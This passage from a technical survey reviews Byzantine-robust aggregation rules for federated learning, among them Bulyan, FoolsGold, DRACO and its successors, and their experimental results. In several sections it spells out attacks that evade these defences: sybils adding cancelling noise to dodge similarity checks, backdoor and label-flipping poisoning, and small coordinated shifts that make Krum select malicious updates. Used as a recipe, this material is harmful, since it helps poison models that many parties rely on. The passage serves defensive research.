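The limit applies to each coordinate, not to the update as a whole. An attacker who moves each of the million coordinates by 0.01 still moves the model by a total distance of 10, the same as before. Later attacks on Bulyan use this kind of small, widespread shift.

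The three steps don't depend on Krum. They work with any selection that contains enough honest updates, including all n updates. Krum is used to preserve the overall guarantee, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, but the proof of that guarantee has a gap. It treats the output as an average of β whole updates that each point roughly along the true gradient, but each coordinate averages values from a different group of clients. A weaker bound still holds. The output's squared distance from the true gradient is at most θ/β times the average squared distance of the selected updates from it. With 39 workers and f = 9, θ/β is 21/3 = 7.

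Guerraoui and colleagues list the same noise condition for Bulyan as for Krum. For n = 39 workers and f = 9, it requires the true gradient to be about 18 times as long as the typical error of an honest update. The condition they list for taking the median of every coordinate, with no Krum stage, requires a factor of only √(n − f), or about 5.5. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't show that the plain median is safer, but the theory gives little reason to run Krum first.

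Another way to shrink the leeway is to apply a rule such as Krum to each layer of the network separately. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* that this preserves (α, f)-resilience. In the example, a layer of 10,000 weights would leave room for a shift of 1 instead of 10. The benefit is smaller in the largest layer, which in image networks often holds most of the weights. The method raised accuracy by up to 16% over the original rules, including Bulyan, when combined with a cap on the length of updates and a distance that compares only their directions.

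### What Bulyan costs

Bulyan runs Krum n − 2f times, but the server computes the distances between updates only once, because they don't change from one pass to the next. After that it only updates the scores, so Bulyan's computation grows as n²d, like Krum's. With 100 clients, f = 20 and the 1.66-million-weight digit network, the second stage adds only a few passes over about 100 million values.

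In the TensorFlow test by Damaskinos and colleagues, Bulyan slowed training by 43% when nobody attacked, more than twice Multi-Krum's slowdown. The test used the smallest group in which Bulyan tolerates four attackers.

### The original experiments

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault first tested whether the one-coordinate attack defeats the older rules. They trained a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 weights on MNIST, and a seven-layer network with about a million weights on CIFAR-10. Besides Krum, they tested GeoMed, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to all the others, and the exhaustive search for the most compact group. For comparison, they trained a model by averaging only the honest updates.

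In the MNIST test of Krum and GeoMed, 27 of the 57 workers were attackers, close to the maximum Krum can tolerate. The attackers stopped after 50 rounds, but neither model recovered in the following 950. On CIFAR-10, 18 of the 39 workers attacked throughout training. By round 1,000, Krum's accuracy had fallen by 33%, and GeoMed had not produced a useful model. The exhaustive search was tested with five attackers among 11 workers. It stayed accurate on both datasets, but failed on CIFAR-10 when the initial step size was five times larger.

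Bulyan can't tolerate that many attackers, so its own tests used 30 honest workers and 9 Byzantine ones, which exactly meets its requirement of n ≥ 4f + 3. On MNIST, Krum and GeoMed still produced useless models at the larger of two step sizes. At the smaller one, they withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary. Bulyan matched the reference. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan was again the only rule the attack didn't affect. This is good evidence that the second filter stops the attack it was built to stop, but the experiments don't include an attack designed against Bulyan itself.

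The last experiment tested how this protection affects learning when nobody attacks. With 39 honest workers and f still set to 9, Bulyan uses the median of all 21 selected updates to choose three values per coordinate, then averages only those three. Its output is therefore noisier than a plain average, and with small batches it learned more slowly. The difference nearly disappeared once each worker used about 24 images per batch on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

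Tijani and colleagues tested the rules against four simpler attacks, two that plant a backdoor triggered by a few pixels and two that switch labels. They counted a rule as holding if the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. Krum and Multi-Krum held in all 11 set-ups in which the attack worked against plain averaging, and Bulyan held in 10. Bulyan failed against a one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 53% of the time, even though Bulyan faced a smaller share of attackers (two of 12 clients per round, compared with two of ten for Krum). Across the three networks they trained, Bulyan's first stage let in a malicious update in 24 of 90 rounds under this backdoor, while Krum and Multi-Krum never did. Bulyan selected six updates per round, and a rule that keeps more updates probably has more chances to keep a bad one. Bulyan's second stage doesn't help if the malicious values lie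 within the honest range. The failure is a single case because its three repeats shared one random seed.

The "Bulyan" baseline in *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) is Multi-Krum. It averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores and does not filter the coordinates, so its results are not results for the full Bulyan rule.

### Multi-Bulyan

Multi-Bulyan, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2019, reduces the number of training steps. In each pass of the first stage, the server records the Krum winner and Multi-Krum's average of the best-scoring updates. It computes the median of each coordinate from the winners, then averages values from the Multi-Krum averages, which are less noisy.

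Without attackers, Multi-Bulyan should learn at about (n − 2f − 2)/n times the speed of plain averaging, which is roughly half for 39 workers and f = 9 and approaches full speed when f is a tiny fraction of n. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 11 workers and f = 2. Multi-Bulyan came close to the accuracy of averaging, while the coordinate-wise median was visibly less accurate. The server's work still grows as n²d, but graphics processors compute distances quickly. With ten million weights, Multi-Bulyan took less time than PyTorch's standard median for up to 15 workers.

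Multi-Bulyan's accuracy test included no attack, and its proof of robustness relies on Bulyan's, which depends on at most f of the selected vectors being malicious. In Multi-Bulyan, a malicious update with a good score, but not the best, can enter the averages of several passes, so one attacker may affect more than one of the vectors that reach the second stage. The bound of order σ/√d therefore needs its own proof, which the paper doesn't give.

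## How does FoolsGold detect many fake clients run by one attacker?

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all require the operator to choose f, the number of malicious clients to tolerate. No choice is safe if an attacker can open accounts at will, because each rule limits how large f can be. With ten honest clients and f sybils, there are n = 10 + f clients in total. Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which fails at the eighth sybil, and Bulyan's requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which fails at the third.

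FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, does not need an assumed number of attackers, f. It detects sybils, the fake clients run by one attacker, by the similarity of their updates. All the sybils push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should point in similar directions, while honest clients with different data push in more varied ones. The server therefore reduces the influence of any client whose updates closely resemble another's. Adding a sybil gains the attacker little and gives the server more evidence of the attack.

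FoolsGold assumes that sybils' updates, though not necessarily identical, resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Fung and colleagues also assume that each class the model has to learn appears in at least one honest client's data, and that secure aggregation is off.

### From similar directions to weights

FoolsGold measures how alike two updates are by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two sybils could evade a distance measure by sending a vector and three times that vector, which are far apart but have a cosine similarity of 1. An attacker can change an update's length freely, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective.

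Updates from a single round are noisy, because each client computes its update on a small random batch, and even two sybils with the same data may diverge. The noise averages out over many rounds, so the full algorithm compares totals. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's new update $\Delta_{i,t}$ to that client's history, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between every two histories. It uses only the model's output layer, where a weight's size shows directly how much it affects the prediction, and it either ignores the small weights there or counts them less.
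3. It finds each client's largest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j cs_{ij}$. One close match is enough to make a client suspect, however many others it differs from.
4. It pardons clients that merely resemble a more suspicious one. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
5. It gives each client the score $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$, then divides all the scores by the largest, so that at least one client has a score of 1.
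6. It replaces each score by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, raising negative results to 0 and lowering results above 1 to 1. This is the logit step, and κ is a setting that Fung and colleagues left at 1.
7. It adds the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_{i,t}$ to the model.

Suppose two of three clients are sybils, A and B, whose histories have a similarity of 0.98. The third client is honest, and its similarity is 0.3 to A and 0.25 to B.

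| | Sybil A | Sybil B | Honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Largest similarity after pardoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.092 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.908 |
| Score after rescaling | 0.022 | 0.022 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pardoning multiplies the honest client's similarities by 0.3/0.98, which reduces 0.3 to 0.092. The sybils' similarities to each other stay at 0.98, because each sybil's closest match has an equally high maximum similarity. The last step turns the sybils' score of 0.022 into −3.3, which the server raises to 0, and the honest client's score of 1 into infinity, which the server lowers to 1.

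Without the logit step, each sybil would keep a weight of 0.022, so 46 of them would together outweigh the honest client. The step prevents this by setting every rescaled score below about 0.38 to zero. It also raises every score above about 0.62 to full weight, which protects honest clients whose updates slightly resemble another client's.

The calculation doesn't identify which client is honest. If A and B were hospitals with similar patients and the third client were the attacker, the same numbers would make the server discard both hospitals' updates and use only the attacker's. Fung and colleagues justify the rescaling by assuming that at least one client is honest, but the client with the highest score may not be honest.

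### Tests with up to 990 sybils

With plain averaging, two sybils were enough to make the model classify 96.2% of the 1s as 7s. Fung and colleagues then tested FoolsGold on the same digits and three other data sets: photographs of ten faces, network intrusion records in 23 classes, and Amazon reviews in 50 classes. Each class belonged to a single honest client. The attacks used one malicious client, a group of five, several groups at once, and 990 sybils against the ten honest clients of the digit task.

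FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the one with 990 sybils, while keeping accuracy high. When the five-sybil attack was run on every pair of digits, it succeeded at most 2% of the time for any pair.

These main experiments used neither the update history nor the filter for important output weights. They therefore tested a simpler rule that compares updates from a single round and then applies pardoning, rescaling and the logit step.

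Fung and colleagues tested three components by switching them off one at a time. Without the history, five sybils evaded the defence when they mixed in 20% honest data and computed each update on a single example, which makes updates very noisy. Without pardoning, the server penalised more honest clients in the network-intrusion task. Without the logit step, the attack by the 990 sybils succeeded.

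In the comparison with Multi-Krum, up to nine sybils attacked ten clients that each held data for a single digit, and Multi-Krum's f always equalled the true number of sybils. Multi-Krum worked until sybils made up about a third of the clients and failed beyond that, while FoolsGold still worked against nine sybils.

The condition in the Krum paper allows almost half of the clients to be malicious, not the third that Fung and colleagues describe as Multi-Krum's theoretical limit. Multi-Krum scores an update only by its nearest neighbours, so Fung and colleagues can't be right that sybils defeat it by dragging the average. They also offer a more plausible explanation, that Multi-Krum keeps the sybils and throws out honest clients because the sybils' updates lie close together, while honest clients with different digits send widely scattered ones.

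The 2020 conference version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, adds two rules to the comparison, one that takes the median of each coordinate and one that averages each coordinate after trimming the extreme values. Both failed as the number of sybils grew.

### How much can honest clients' data overlap?

Giving each honest client its own class suits FoolsGold, because it makes honest updates as different as possible. Fung and colleagues therefore varied how much the clients' data overlapped. At 0% each client held one class, and at 100% each held a uniform sample of all the classes. They tested five levels of overlap among the honest clients with each of the same five levels among five sybils who relabelled 0s as 1s, which gave 25 combinations for each data set.

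The reported attack rates are below 1% on both the digits and the faces, but the chart in the conference version shows 1.2% for one combination on the faces and no more than 0.8% elsewhere. Even honest clients with uniform samples apparently sent updates different enough to escape suspicion, because each used a different random batch.

That may depend on leaving out the history. Adding up many updates removes the random noise, which exposes sybils but also makes the updates of honest clients with similar data more alike. The theory in the preprint's appendix has the same problem. The argument is that training converges as if only honest clients took part, provided that FoolsGold gives every sybil a weight of 0 and every honest client a weight of 1. With κ = 1, every honest client gets a weight of 1 only if no two honest clients' ideal updates have a similarity above about 0.38. Clients with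 the same kind of data have nearly the same ideal update, so their similarity is close to 1 and the argument doesn't cover them.

The theorem also gives a convergence rate of 1/T² over T rounds. Training on noisy gradients cannot converge that fast in general, so the theorem's conditions are more useful than its rate.

### A lone attacker, or an honest lookalike

FoolsGold looks for clients that send similar updates, and it performed worst against a single malicious client. Fung and colleagues suggest running it together with Multi-Krum set to f = 1. They tested the combination on the digits against simultaneous attacks by five sybils and a lone client that sent the poisoned model directly. FoolsGold alone missed the lone client and Multi-Krum alone failed against the sybils, but the combination stopped both.

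When used with FoolsGold, Multi-Krum with f = 1 drops one update per round even when nobody is attacking. With uneven data, that update probably comes from an unusual honest client, and the test doesn't measure the effect of losing it. Fung and colleagues call Multi-Krum unsuitable for uneven data.

A lone attacker can also do harm if its updates resemble an honest client's. When one client tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model classify marked images as 7s, the attack rate was zero, but the model's accuracy fell below 80% because it no longer recognised real 7s. The attacker and the honest client with the 7s probably both pushed the model towards predicting 7, so FoolsGold treated them as colluding. In the network-intrusion task, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client for colluding with a lone attacker.

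### Sybils that hide their resemblance

An attacker who knows the rule can make its sybils look different on purpose. Suppose two sybils both want to send the vector a. They pick a random vector ζ at right angles to it and send

$$v_1 = a + \zeta, \qquad v_2 = a - \zeta.$$

The noise cancels in the sum, which is still 2a. But the cosine similarity of the two updates is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert \zeta\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert \zeta\rVert^2},$$

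which is 0 when ζ is as long as a, and negative when it is longer. Images of digits make this easy, because the pixels near the edges are almost always black. The attacker can put all its noise into the weights for those pixels without weakening the attack.

The simplified rule from the main experiments, which compares all the weights, fails against this attack. When FoolsGold compared only the largest 10% or fewer, it excluded the noise and the attack rate fell to almost zero. Comparing only the largest 1% began to reduce accuracy, because honest clients then also appeared to collude. Counting each weight in proportion to its size worked about as well as the best cut-off and doesn't require the operator to choose one.

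The second informed attack exploits the history. The sybils calculate how similar they are to one another and send a poisoned update only when the similarity is below a threshold M. Otherwise they send noise that cancels out. FoolsGold caught them when M was above 0.27. With a low M they escaped, but they poisoned the model so rarely that the attacker needed more of them. At M = 0.01 the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client with contrary data, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging.

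Fung and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't know how many honest clients are taking part, so it can't easily tell how many fake clients it needs. This is a weak obstacle if accounts are cheap, because the attacker can create more than enough. FoolsGold raises the cost of the attack roughly tenfold, but it was meant to stop attackers who can add clients at almost no cost.

### The narrower claims of 2020

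The preprint concludes that FoolsGold outperforms earlier defences "across all scenarios", including those with informed attackers. The conference version makes a narrower claim. It sorts sybils by their data, their coordination and whether they stay in the system, and claims protection only against targeted poisoning by clones that train on identical data and stay. Its conclusion states that FoolsGold doesn't defend well against coordinated strategies, and lists the cancelling noise, the adaptive timing and distributed backdoors, in which each sybil plants a different piece of the trigger.

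FoolsGold requires sybils to remain because its history works only if the server can recognise returning clients. A sybil that rejoins under a new name starts with an empty record. Honest phones that take part only once never build up a record, so the history, like momentum, suits hospitals better than phones.

The conference version also introduces training inflation, an attack that wastes everyone's computation by prolonging training for as long as the attacker likes. Operators often stop training once the updates become small or the error stops falling. Five sybils among ten honest clients kept the model from ever meeting such a condition. Multi-Krum didn't stop them with f = 2, but it did when f exceeded the number of sybils.

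### Independent tests

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging with a small image network on CIFAR-10. They also stress how much computation it needs, since the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of clients. Fung and colleagues measured less than 1.5 seconds per run with 50 clients, so the computation becomes a problem only for much larger groups.

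Werthenbach and Pouwelse's own method, SybilWall, applies the similarity rule to networks without a server, where participants combine their neighbours' models. Participants also pass on signed model histories so that others can compare sybils attached to different neighbours. SybilWall made large numbers of sybils less useful, and attackers who used fewer succeeded more often.

A larger benchmark, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was much less favourable. It tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Seven of the attacks poison the clients' training data, and some of those also manipulate the update. The table gives the averages over these seven attacks on the digits.

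| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.7% | 32.5% |
| FoolsGold | 49.9% | 47.9% |

Plain averaging stayed accurate under the same attacks, so FoolsGold's weights must have caused most of the loss in accuracy. FoolsGold did worst when clients trained for several steps before reporting, with accuracy of 42.6% on even data and 24.8% on uneven data, compared with 69.6% and 62.4% when clients sent a single gradient. Fung and colleagues had found almost no difference between these two ways of training. Zhang and colleagues blame settings that don't adapt to the data, both for these results and for the crashes that left them without figures for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 under the other eight attacks.

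FoolsGold did better on the digits against those eight attacks, which manipulate the update directly. With uneven data and single gradients, the model's average accuracy was 81.1% with FoolsGold, 47.0% with plain averaging and 46.0% with Multi-Krum. Averaged over both kinds of data and both ways of training, FoolsGold's lead was smaller, with 70.3% accuracy against 62.4% for plain averaging and 57.2% for Multi-Krum.

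*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), by Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, is the most direct test of the similarity assumption. They split records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Their version of FoolsGold used each client's update history but not the feature weighting. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5.

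The sybils joined at round 10 of 50. When they all sent the same random vector, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even with 15 sybils (60% of all participants), compared with 0.889 without an attack. When ten sybils trained on real records with the labels reversed, the AUC was 0.892 with FoolsGold, 0.113 with Krum and 0.186 with the coordinate-wise median. FoolsGold detected the sybils by their shared goal and never gave them as much as 4% of the total weight.

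Then each sybil added its own random noise to the shared vector. When the noise was as strong as the vector, the expected similarity between sybils was 0.5, lower than the similarity between the hospitals, whose updates carried the same medical signal. FoolsGold therefore penalised the hospitals. Five sybils held about a third of the weight when they joined and all of it by round 26. The AUC ended at 0.464.

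For example, if the hospitals' histories had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, their score would be 0.1 and the sybils' 0.5. Rescaling turns these scores into 0.2 and 1, and the logit step then turns them into 0 and 1.

The attack failed with weaker noise. With ten sybils and noise at 0.3 times the strength of the vector, which gives them a similarity of about 0.92, the AUC was 0.893. The attacker therefore has to make the sybils less alike than the honest clients are, which takes less noise when the hospitals' data are more similar. The filter for important features probably wouldn't have helped, because the noise covered every weight. The attack also falls outside the conference version's claim, since random vectors wreck the model in general instead of planting a particular error. But an attacker can choose that goal. Krum failed against ten identical sybils but withstood ten of these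 noisy ones, with an AUC of 0.897.

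## How does DRACO recover the exact gradient, and does it fit federated learning?

Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold all judge an update by comparing it with updates that other participants computed on other data, so they can miss a clever fake or mistake an unusual hospital's honest update for one. DRACO avoids this by having several workers compute the same gradient on the same examples. Honest workers get the same answer, so any other answer is wrong, even if it looks plausible.

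Chen and colleagues borrowed the method from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damaged parts. The server owns the training data and decides which gradients each worker computes. Each worker combines its gradients into one vector, and the server uses these vectors to recover the exact sum that an honest cluster would have produced. It does this in every round, so the final model is identical to the one the same training would have produced without an attack. Convergence proofs for ordinary training therefore still apply, without a noise condition like Krum's.

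### Why every gradient needs 2f + 1 workers

Suppose four workers compute the same gradient and two of them are malicious. If two report 1 and two report −1, the server can't tell which pair is malicious. A fifth, honest worker breaks the tie, because three honest answers outvote two false ones. In general, the server needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient to withstand f malicious workers (Chen and colleagues write s for f).

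They prove that no cleverer encoding can get by with fewer. Suppose only 2f workers compute some gradient g, and compare two situations:

- In the first, g is 1. Half of the 2f workers are malicious and send whatever they would honestly have sent if g were −1.
- In the second, g is −1. The other half are malicious and send whatever they would honestly have sent if g were 1.

The server receives the same messages in both situations, because the remaining workers never computed g and their messages don't depend on it. It must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

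The computation each worker must do in DRACO grows with the number of attackers, regardless of the size of the cluster. With 100 workers and f = 20, each worker does 41 times as much computation as in ordinary training, while Krum requires no extra computation from the workers. DRACO tolerates at most (n − 1)/2 attackers, and at that limit every worker computes the whole batch.

### Voting in groups

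In the simpler of DRACO's two schemes, the repetition code, the server divides the n workers into groups of r = 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same examples. Each worker sends the sum of its gradients. The server takes the majority answer in each group and adds these answers together. The server's work grows as nd, compared with n²d for Krum.

Suppose six workers are split into two groups of three, with f = 1. The first group reports 3, 3 and 2.9, and the second reports −6, −6 and −6. The server adds the majority value from each group and outputs 3 − 6 = −3. A distance-based rule would probably accept the malicious 2.9 because it is so close to the honest answers, but the vote rejects it because two workers got exactly 3. The two groups evidently have different examples, but this doesn't matter because the server never compares the groups. So DRACO is immune to both small, well-hidden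 shifts and uneven data.

The protection ends abruptly if there are more attackers than the operator planned for. Two attackers in the first group could both report one million, and the server would accept that value.

### Locating the false answers

The groups are all the same size only if 2f + 1 divides n. The other scheme, the cyclic code, does not require this. It arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones, with each worker starting one place after the previous worker. Each worker multiplies its gradients by fixed weights and sends the sum.

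With four workers and f = 1, each worker computes three of the four gradients. Suppose the gradients are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, which sum to 4. The weights below are simpler than the ones Chen and colleagues use but work the same way.

| Worker | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄ | 6.3 |
| 2 | −g₁ + g₃ + 2g₄ | 2.3 |
| 3 | −2g₁ − g₂ + g₄ | −1.7 |
| 4 | −3g₁ − 2g₂ − g₃ | −5.7 |

Each value is 4 less than the one before, because worker j's message equals (g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 4g₄) minus j times the sum of the gradients. The honest messages therefore lie on a straight line whose slope is minus that sum, and any two of them are enough to find it.

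Now suppose worker 3 sends 10 instead of −1.7. The three pairs of workers that exclude worker 3 all give a sum of 4. The three pairs that include it give −1.85, −7.7 and 15.7, so the correct answer wins the vote. Checking every combination doesn't scale, however. With 45 workers and f = 5, the server needs 35 honest messages to recover the sum, and there are about 3.2 billion ways to choose 35 workers from 45.

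The decoder therefore finds the false messages directly. Whenever the four messages $z_1$ to $z_4$ lie on a line, the checks $z_1 - 2z_2 + z_3$ and $z_2 - 2z_3 + z_4$ are both zero. With worker 3's false message, they are 11.7 and −23.4. An error $e$ in worker 3's message adds $e$ to the first check and $-2e$ to the second. No other worker's error produces that ratio, so the server can discard message 3 and compute the sum from the others.

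The full version runs 2f such checks, with weights taken from the Fourier transform, and solves a small system of equations to find up to f false messages. The server doesn't have to repeat this for each of the d coordinates, because it first reduces each message to a single number by taking its dot product with a random vector. An error escapes detection only if it is exactly perpendicular to that vector, which has probability zero. Computers round their results, so an implementation has to treat very small values as zero.

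### What the protection costs

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 worker machines rented from Amazon. In each round, one, three or five randomly chosen workers were malicious and sent either −100 times their true gradient or a vector with −100 in every entry. They mainly compared DRACO with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

DRACO converged in every experiment, while plain averaging sometimes failed with a single attacker. On CIFAR-10 with reversed gradients, DRACO reached 90% accuracy and the geometric median never did. When both methods reached the same accuracy, DRACO was 1.9 to 6.1 times as fast on handwritten digits and up to 19 times as fast on movie reviews. The abstract's claim of a speed-up of up to "orders of magnitude" goes further than these figures support.

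The table shows the average seconds per training step for ResNet-152, a large image network. Five of the 45 workers sent the constant vector.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding | Decoding or aggregating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
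| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75.0 |

With f = 5, DRACO computes every gradient 11 times. Its workers took about 13 times as long to compute their gradients as in ordinary training with the repetition code, and about 14 times as long with the cyclic code. DRACO still finished each step much faster than the geometric median because the server had much less computation to do. The comparison would probably be less favourable to DRACO against a robust rule that needs less computation. In the AggregaThor test described earlier, Multi-Krum slowed training by only 19%, although that was on a smaller network with 19 workers.

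In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 15 workers and raised the number of attackers from one to seven. The time needed to reach 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely increased, which they attribute to communication taking up most of each step. With seven attackers, though, every worker processes the entire batch, so the cluster computes the gradient no faster than one machine would.

### Getting by with fewer copies

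The bound of 2f + 1 assumes that the server computes no gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) shows that f + 1 copies are enough if the server computes up to f gradients. When two workers send different sums, the server requests the sum over one half of the examples from both, then keeps halving the part where their sums differ until one example is left. It computes that example's gradient itself to identify which worker sent a false value. With f = 5, this cuts the number of copies from 11 to 6, and the final answer is still exact. The method works only if the server has the data.

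Other successors keep the redundancy low by accepting an approximate gradient. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) takes the majority vote in small groups of workers, then applies a rule such as Multi-Krum or Bulyan to the winners. In its tests, 45 workers, five of them malicious, formed 15 groups of three. Attackers need at least two workers in a group to control its vote. If the groups are random, attackers win 0.43 of the 15 votes on average, so the malicious share falls from 11% of workers to about 3% of votes before the second rule is applied.

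They tested this against an attack that hides small shifts within the normal spread of the gradients. On CIFAR-10, adding the vote raised accuracy from 45% to 80% with Multi-Krum and from 43% to 77% with Bulyan. However, each worker computed three times as many gradients with the vote as without it. A fairer test would have let Multi-Krum and Bulyan alone use the same computation on larger batches, which would have shrunk the spread that the attack exploits.

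The low average depends on attackers being assigned to groups at random. In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) consider an attacker who knows the assignment and chooses which workers to corrupt. They distribute the copies so that any two workers have few parts in common. With 15 workers, they divide each batch into 25 parts and give each part to three workers, so that no two workers share more than one part. The table shows the largest share of the gradients that such an attacker can corrupt.

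| Attackers among 15 workers | No copies | Three copies, fixed groups | Three copies, ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

Fixed groups do worse than no copies in every row, because two attackers in the same group also cancel an honest worker's work. ByzShield has the same problem once there are six attackers. It takes the median of each coordinate after the vote, and on CIFAR-10 it averaged about 20% higher accuracy than earlier methods under the most sophisticated attacks.

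The same group later used overlapping assignments to identify the attackers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents Aspis, which gives a different part of the batch to each possible trio of workers. With seven workers, there are 35 parts, and any two workers share five. If the server expects at most q attackers, it flags any worker whose answers conflict with those of more than q others. Honest workers conflict only with attackers, so the server never flags them. A variant, Aspis+, reshuffles the assignments every round and caught all the attackers within about five rounds when they were randomly chosen and colluded only in limited ways.

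### Could clients check one another's work?

All these schemes need several participants to hold the same examples, which is the kind of copying federated learning exists to avoid. For ten hospitals to withstand two malicious members, five of them would have to hold each patient's record. If 50 of 5,000 phones in a round were malicious, whatever a person typed would have to be on 101 phones.

Researchers who work on redundancy acknowledge this limit. Rajput and colleagues write that DETOX "is not privacy preserving", because the server owns the data and divides it among the workers, and they leave a federated version to future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues write that their method and the ones they compare it with "do not apply to federated learning".

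A majority vote also requires honest participants to send bit-for-bit identical results. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ensured this in their cluster, and suggest grouping nearly equal results where machines differ in precision. Phones with different processors would need such a tolerance. They would also have to use the same examples in the same order, and small rounding differences could grow over many local training steps. Allowing for larger differences would let an attacker shift the result further without being noticed.

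Recent work on redundancy has mostly focused on data centres. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, give different devices overlapping data, which makes honest messages more alike and so easier for an ordinary robust rule to tell from false ones. This needs fewer copies than DRACO but recovers the gradient only approximately. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, give every device the whole training set, although each computes on only part of it each round. Both methods reduce the problem of uneven data by copying the data, which a federation of hospitals can't do.

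One compromise is to copy only data that isn't sensitive. In *Approximate Gradient Coding for Privacy-Flexible Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Makkonen, Niemelä and colleagues, 2024), each client shares the data it considers non-private with a few randomly chosen clients. By the paper's formula, if each of ten clients shares a tenth of its data with four others, the unevenness of the labels (measured as a squared distance from an even split) falls by about half. The shared copies also help when clients drop out. But the method isn't designed to stop malicious clients. Each private example still exists in only one copy, so by the 2f + 1 bound, the server can't verify the gradient computed on it if there is even one attacker.

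A code can also hide the data or the gradients. In secure gradient coding, the receiver learns the sum of the gradients and nothing else about the data. In *On Secure Gradient Coding with Uncoded Groupwise Keys* (2026), however, each data set still goes to several servers, which need it to compute the gradients. CodedSecAgg protects the data by spreading encoded pieces of each client's data over several devices. According to *CLIP* (2025), CodedSecAgg is meant to cope with slow connections and works only for linear regression.

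Exact codes of this kind are restricted to simple models because they need the calculation to be linear or at least polynomial, so that computing on encoded data gives an encoded result. Hofmeister and colleagues point out that the gradients used in machine learning usually come from highly non-linear functions. Approximate codes can relax this requirement, and both *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing applied to general distributed learning* (2025) and *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) pursue private versions.

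Even a private version of DRACO that worked for neural networks would guarantee only that participants computed correctly on the data they received. In DRACO the data come from the trusted server, but in federated learning they come from the clients, so a malicious client could contribute images of 1s labelled as 7s, as in the sybil experiment by Fung and colleagues. Honest participants would all compute the same gradient from those images, and the vote would accept it.

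## How well do the rules hold up against informed attackers and uneven data?

DRACO's exact check doesn't work in federated learning, because clients would have to hold one another's data. So the server can only compare updates computed on different data and reject those that look unusual. An attacker who knows this can send updates that look ordinary. Uneven data also helps the attacker, because some honest updates look more unusual than the malicious ones.

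### Small shifts that add up

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do harm without changing any one weight a lot, which the early defences had assumed was necessary. The attackers shift every weight in their updates by about one standard deviation of the honest values, in the same direction every round. No single value stands out, since many honest values lie just as far from the average. But honest errors are random and mostly cancel over time, while the shift accumulates. Over 100 rounds, random errors of size 1 add up to about 10, and a constant shift of 1 adds up to 100.

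Krum ranks such an update above honest ones. In the million-weight model, honest values have a standard deviation of 0.01 on each coordinate, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 200. An update shifted by 0.01 on every coordinate is also about 200 from each honest one. Suppose 10 of 51 workers send this same vector. With f = 10, Krum scores each update on its 39 nearest neighbours, so an honest update scores about 39 × 200 = 7,800. A malicious one has nine identical copies at distance zero, so it scores about 30 × 200 = 6,000. Krum selects the malicious update because it has the lowest score.

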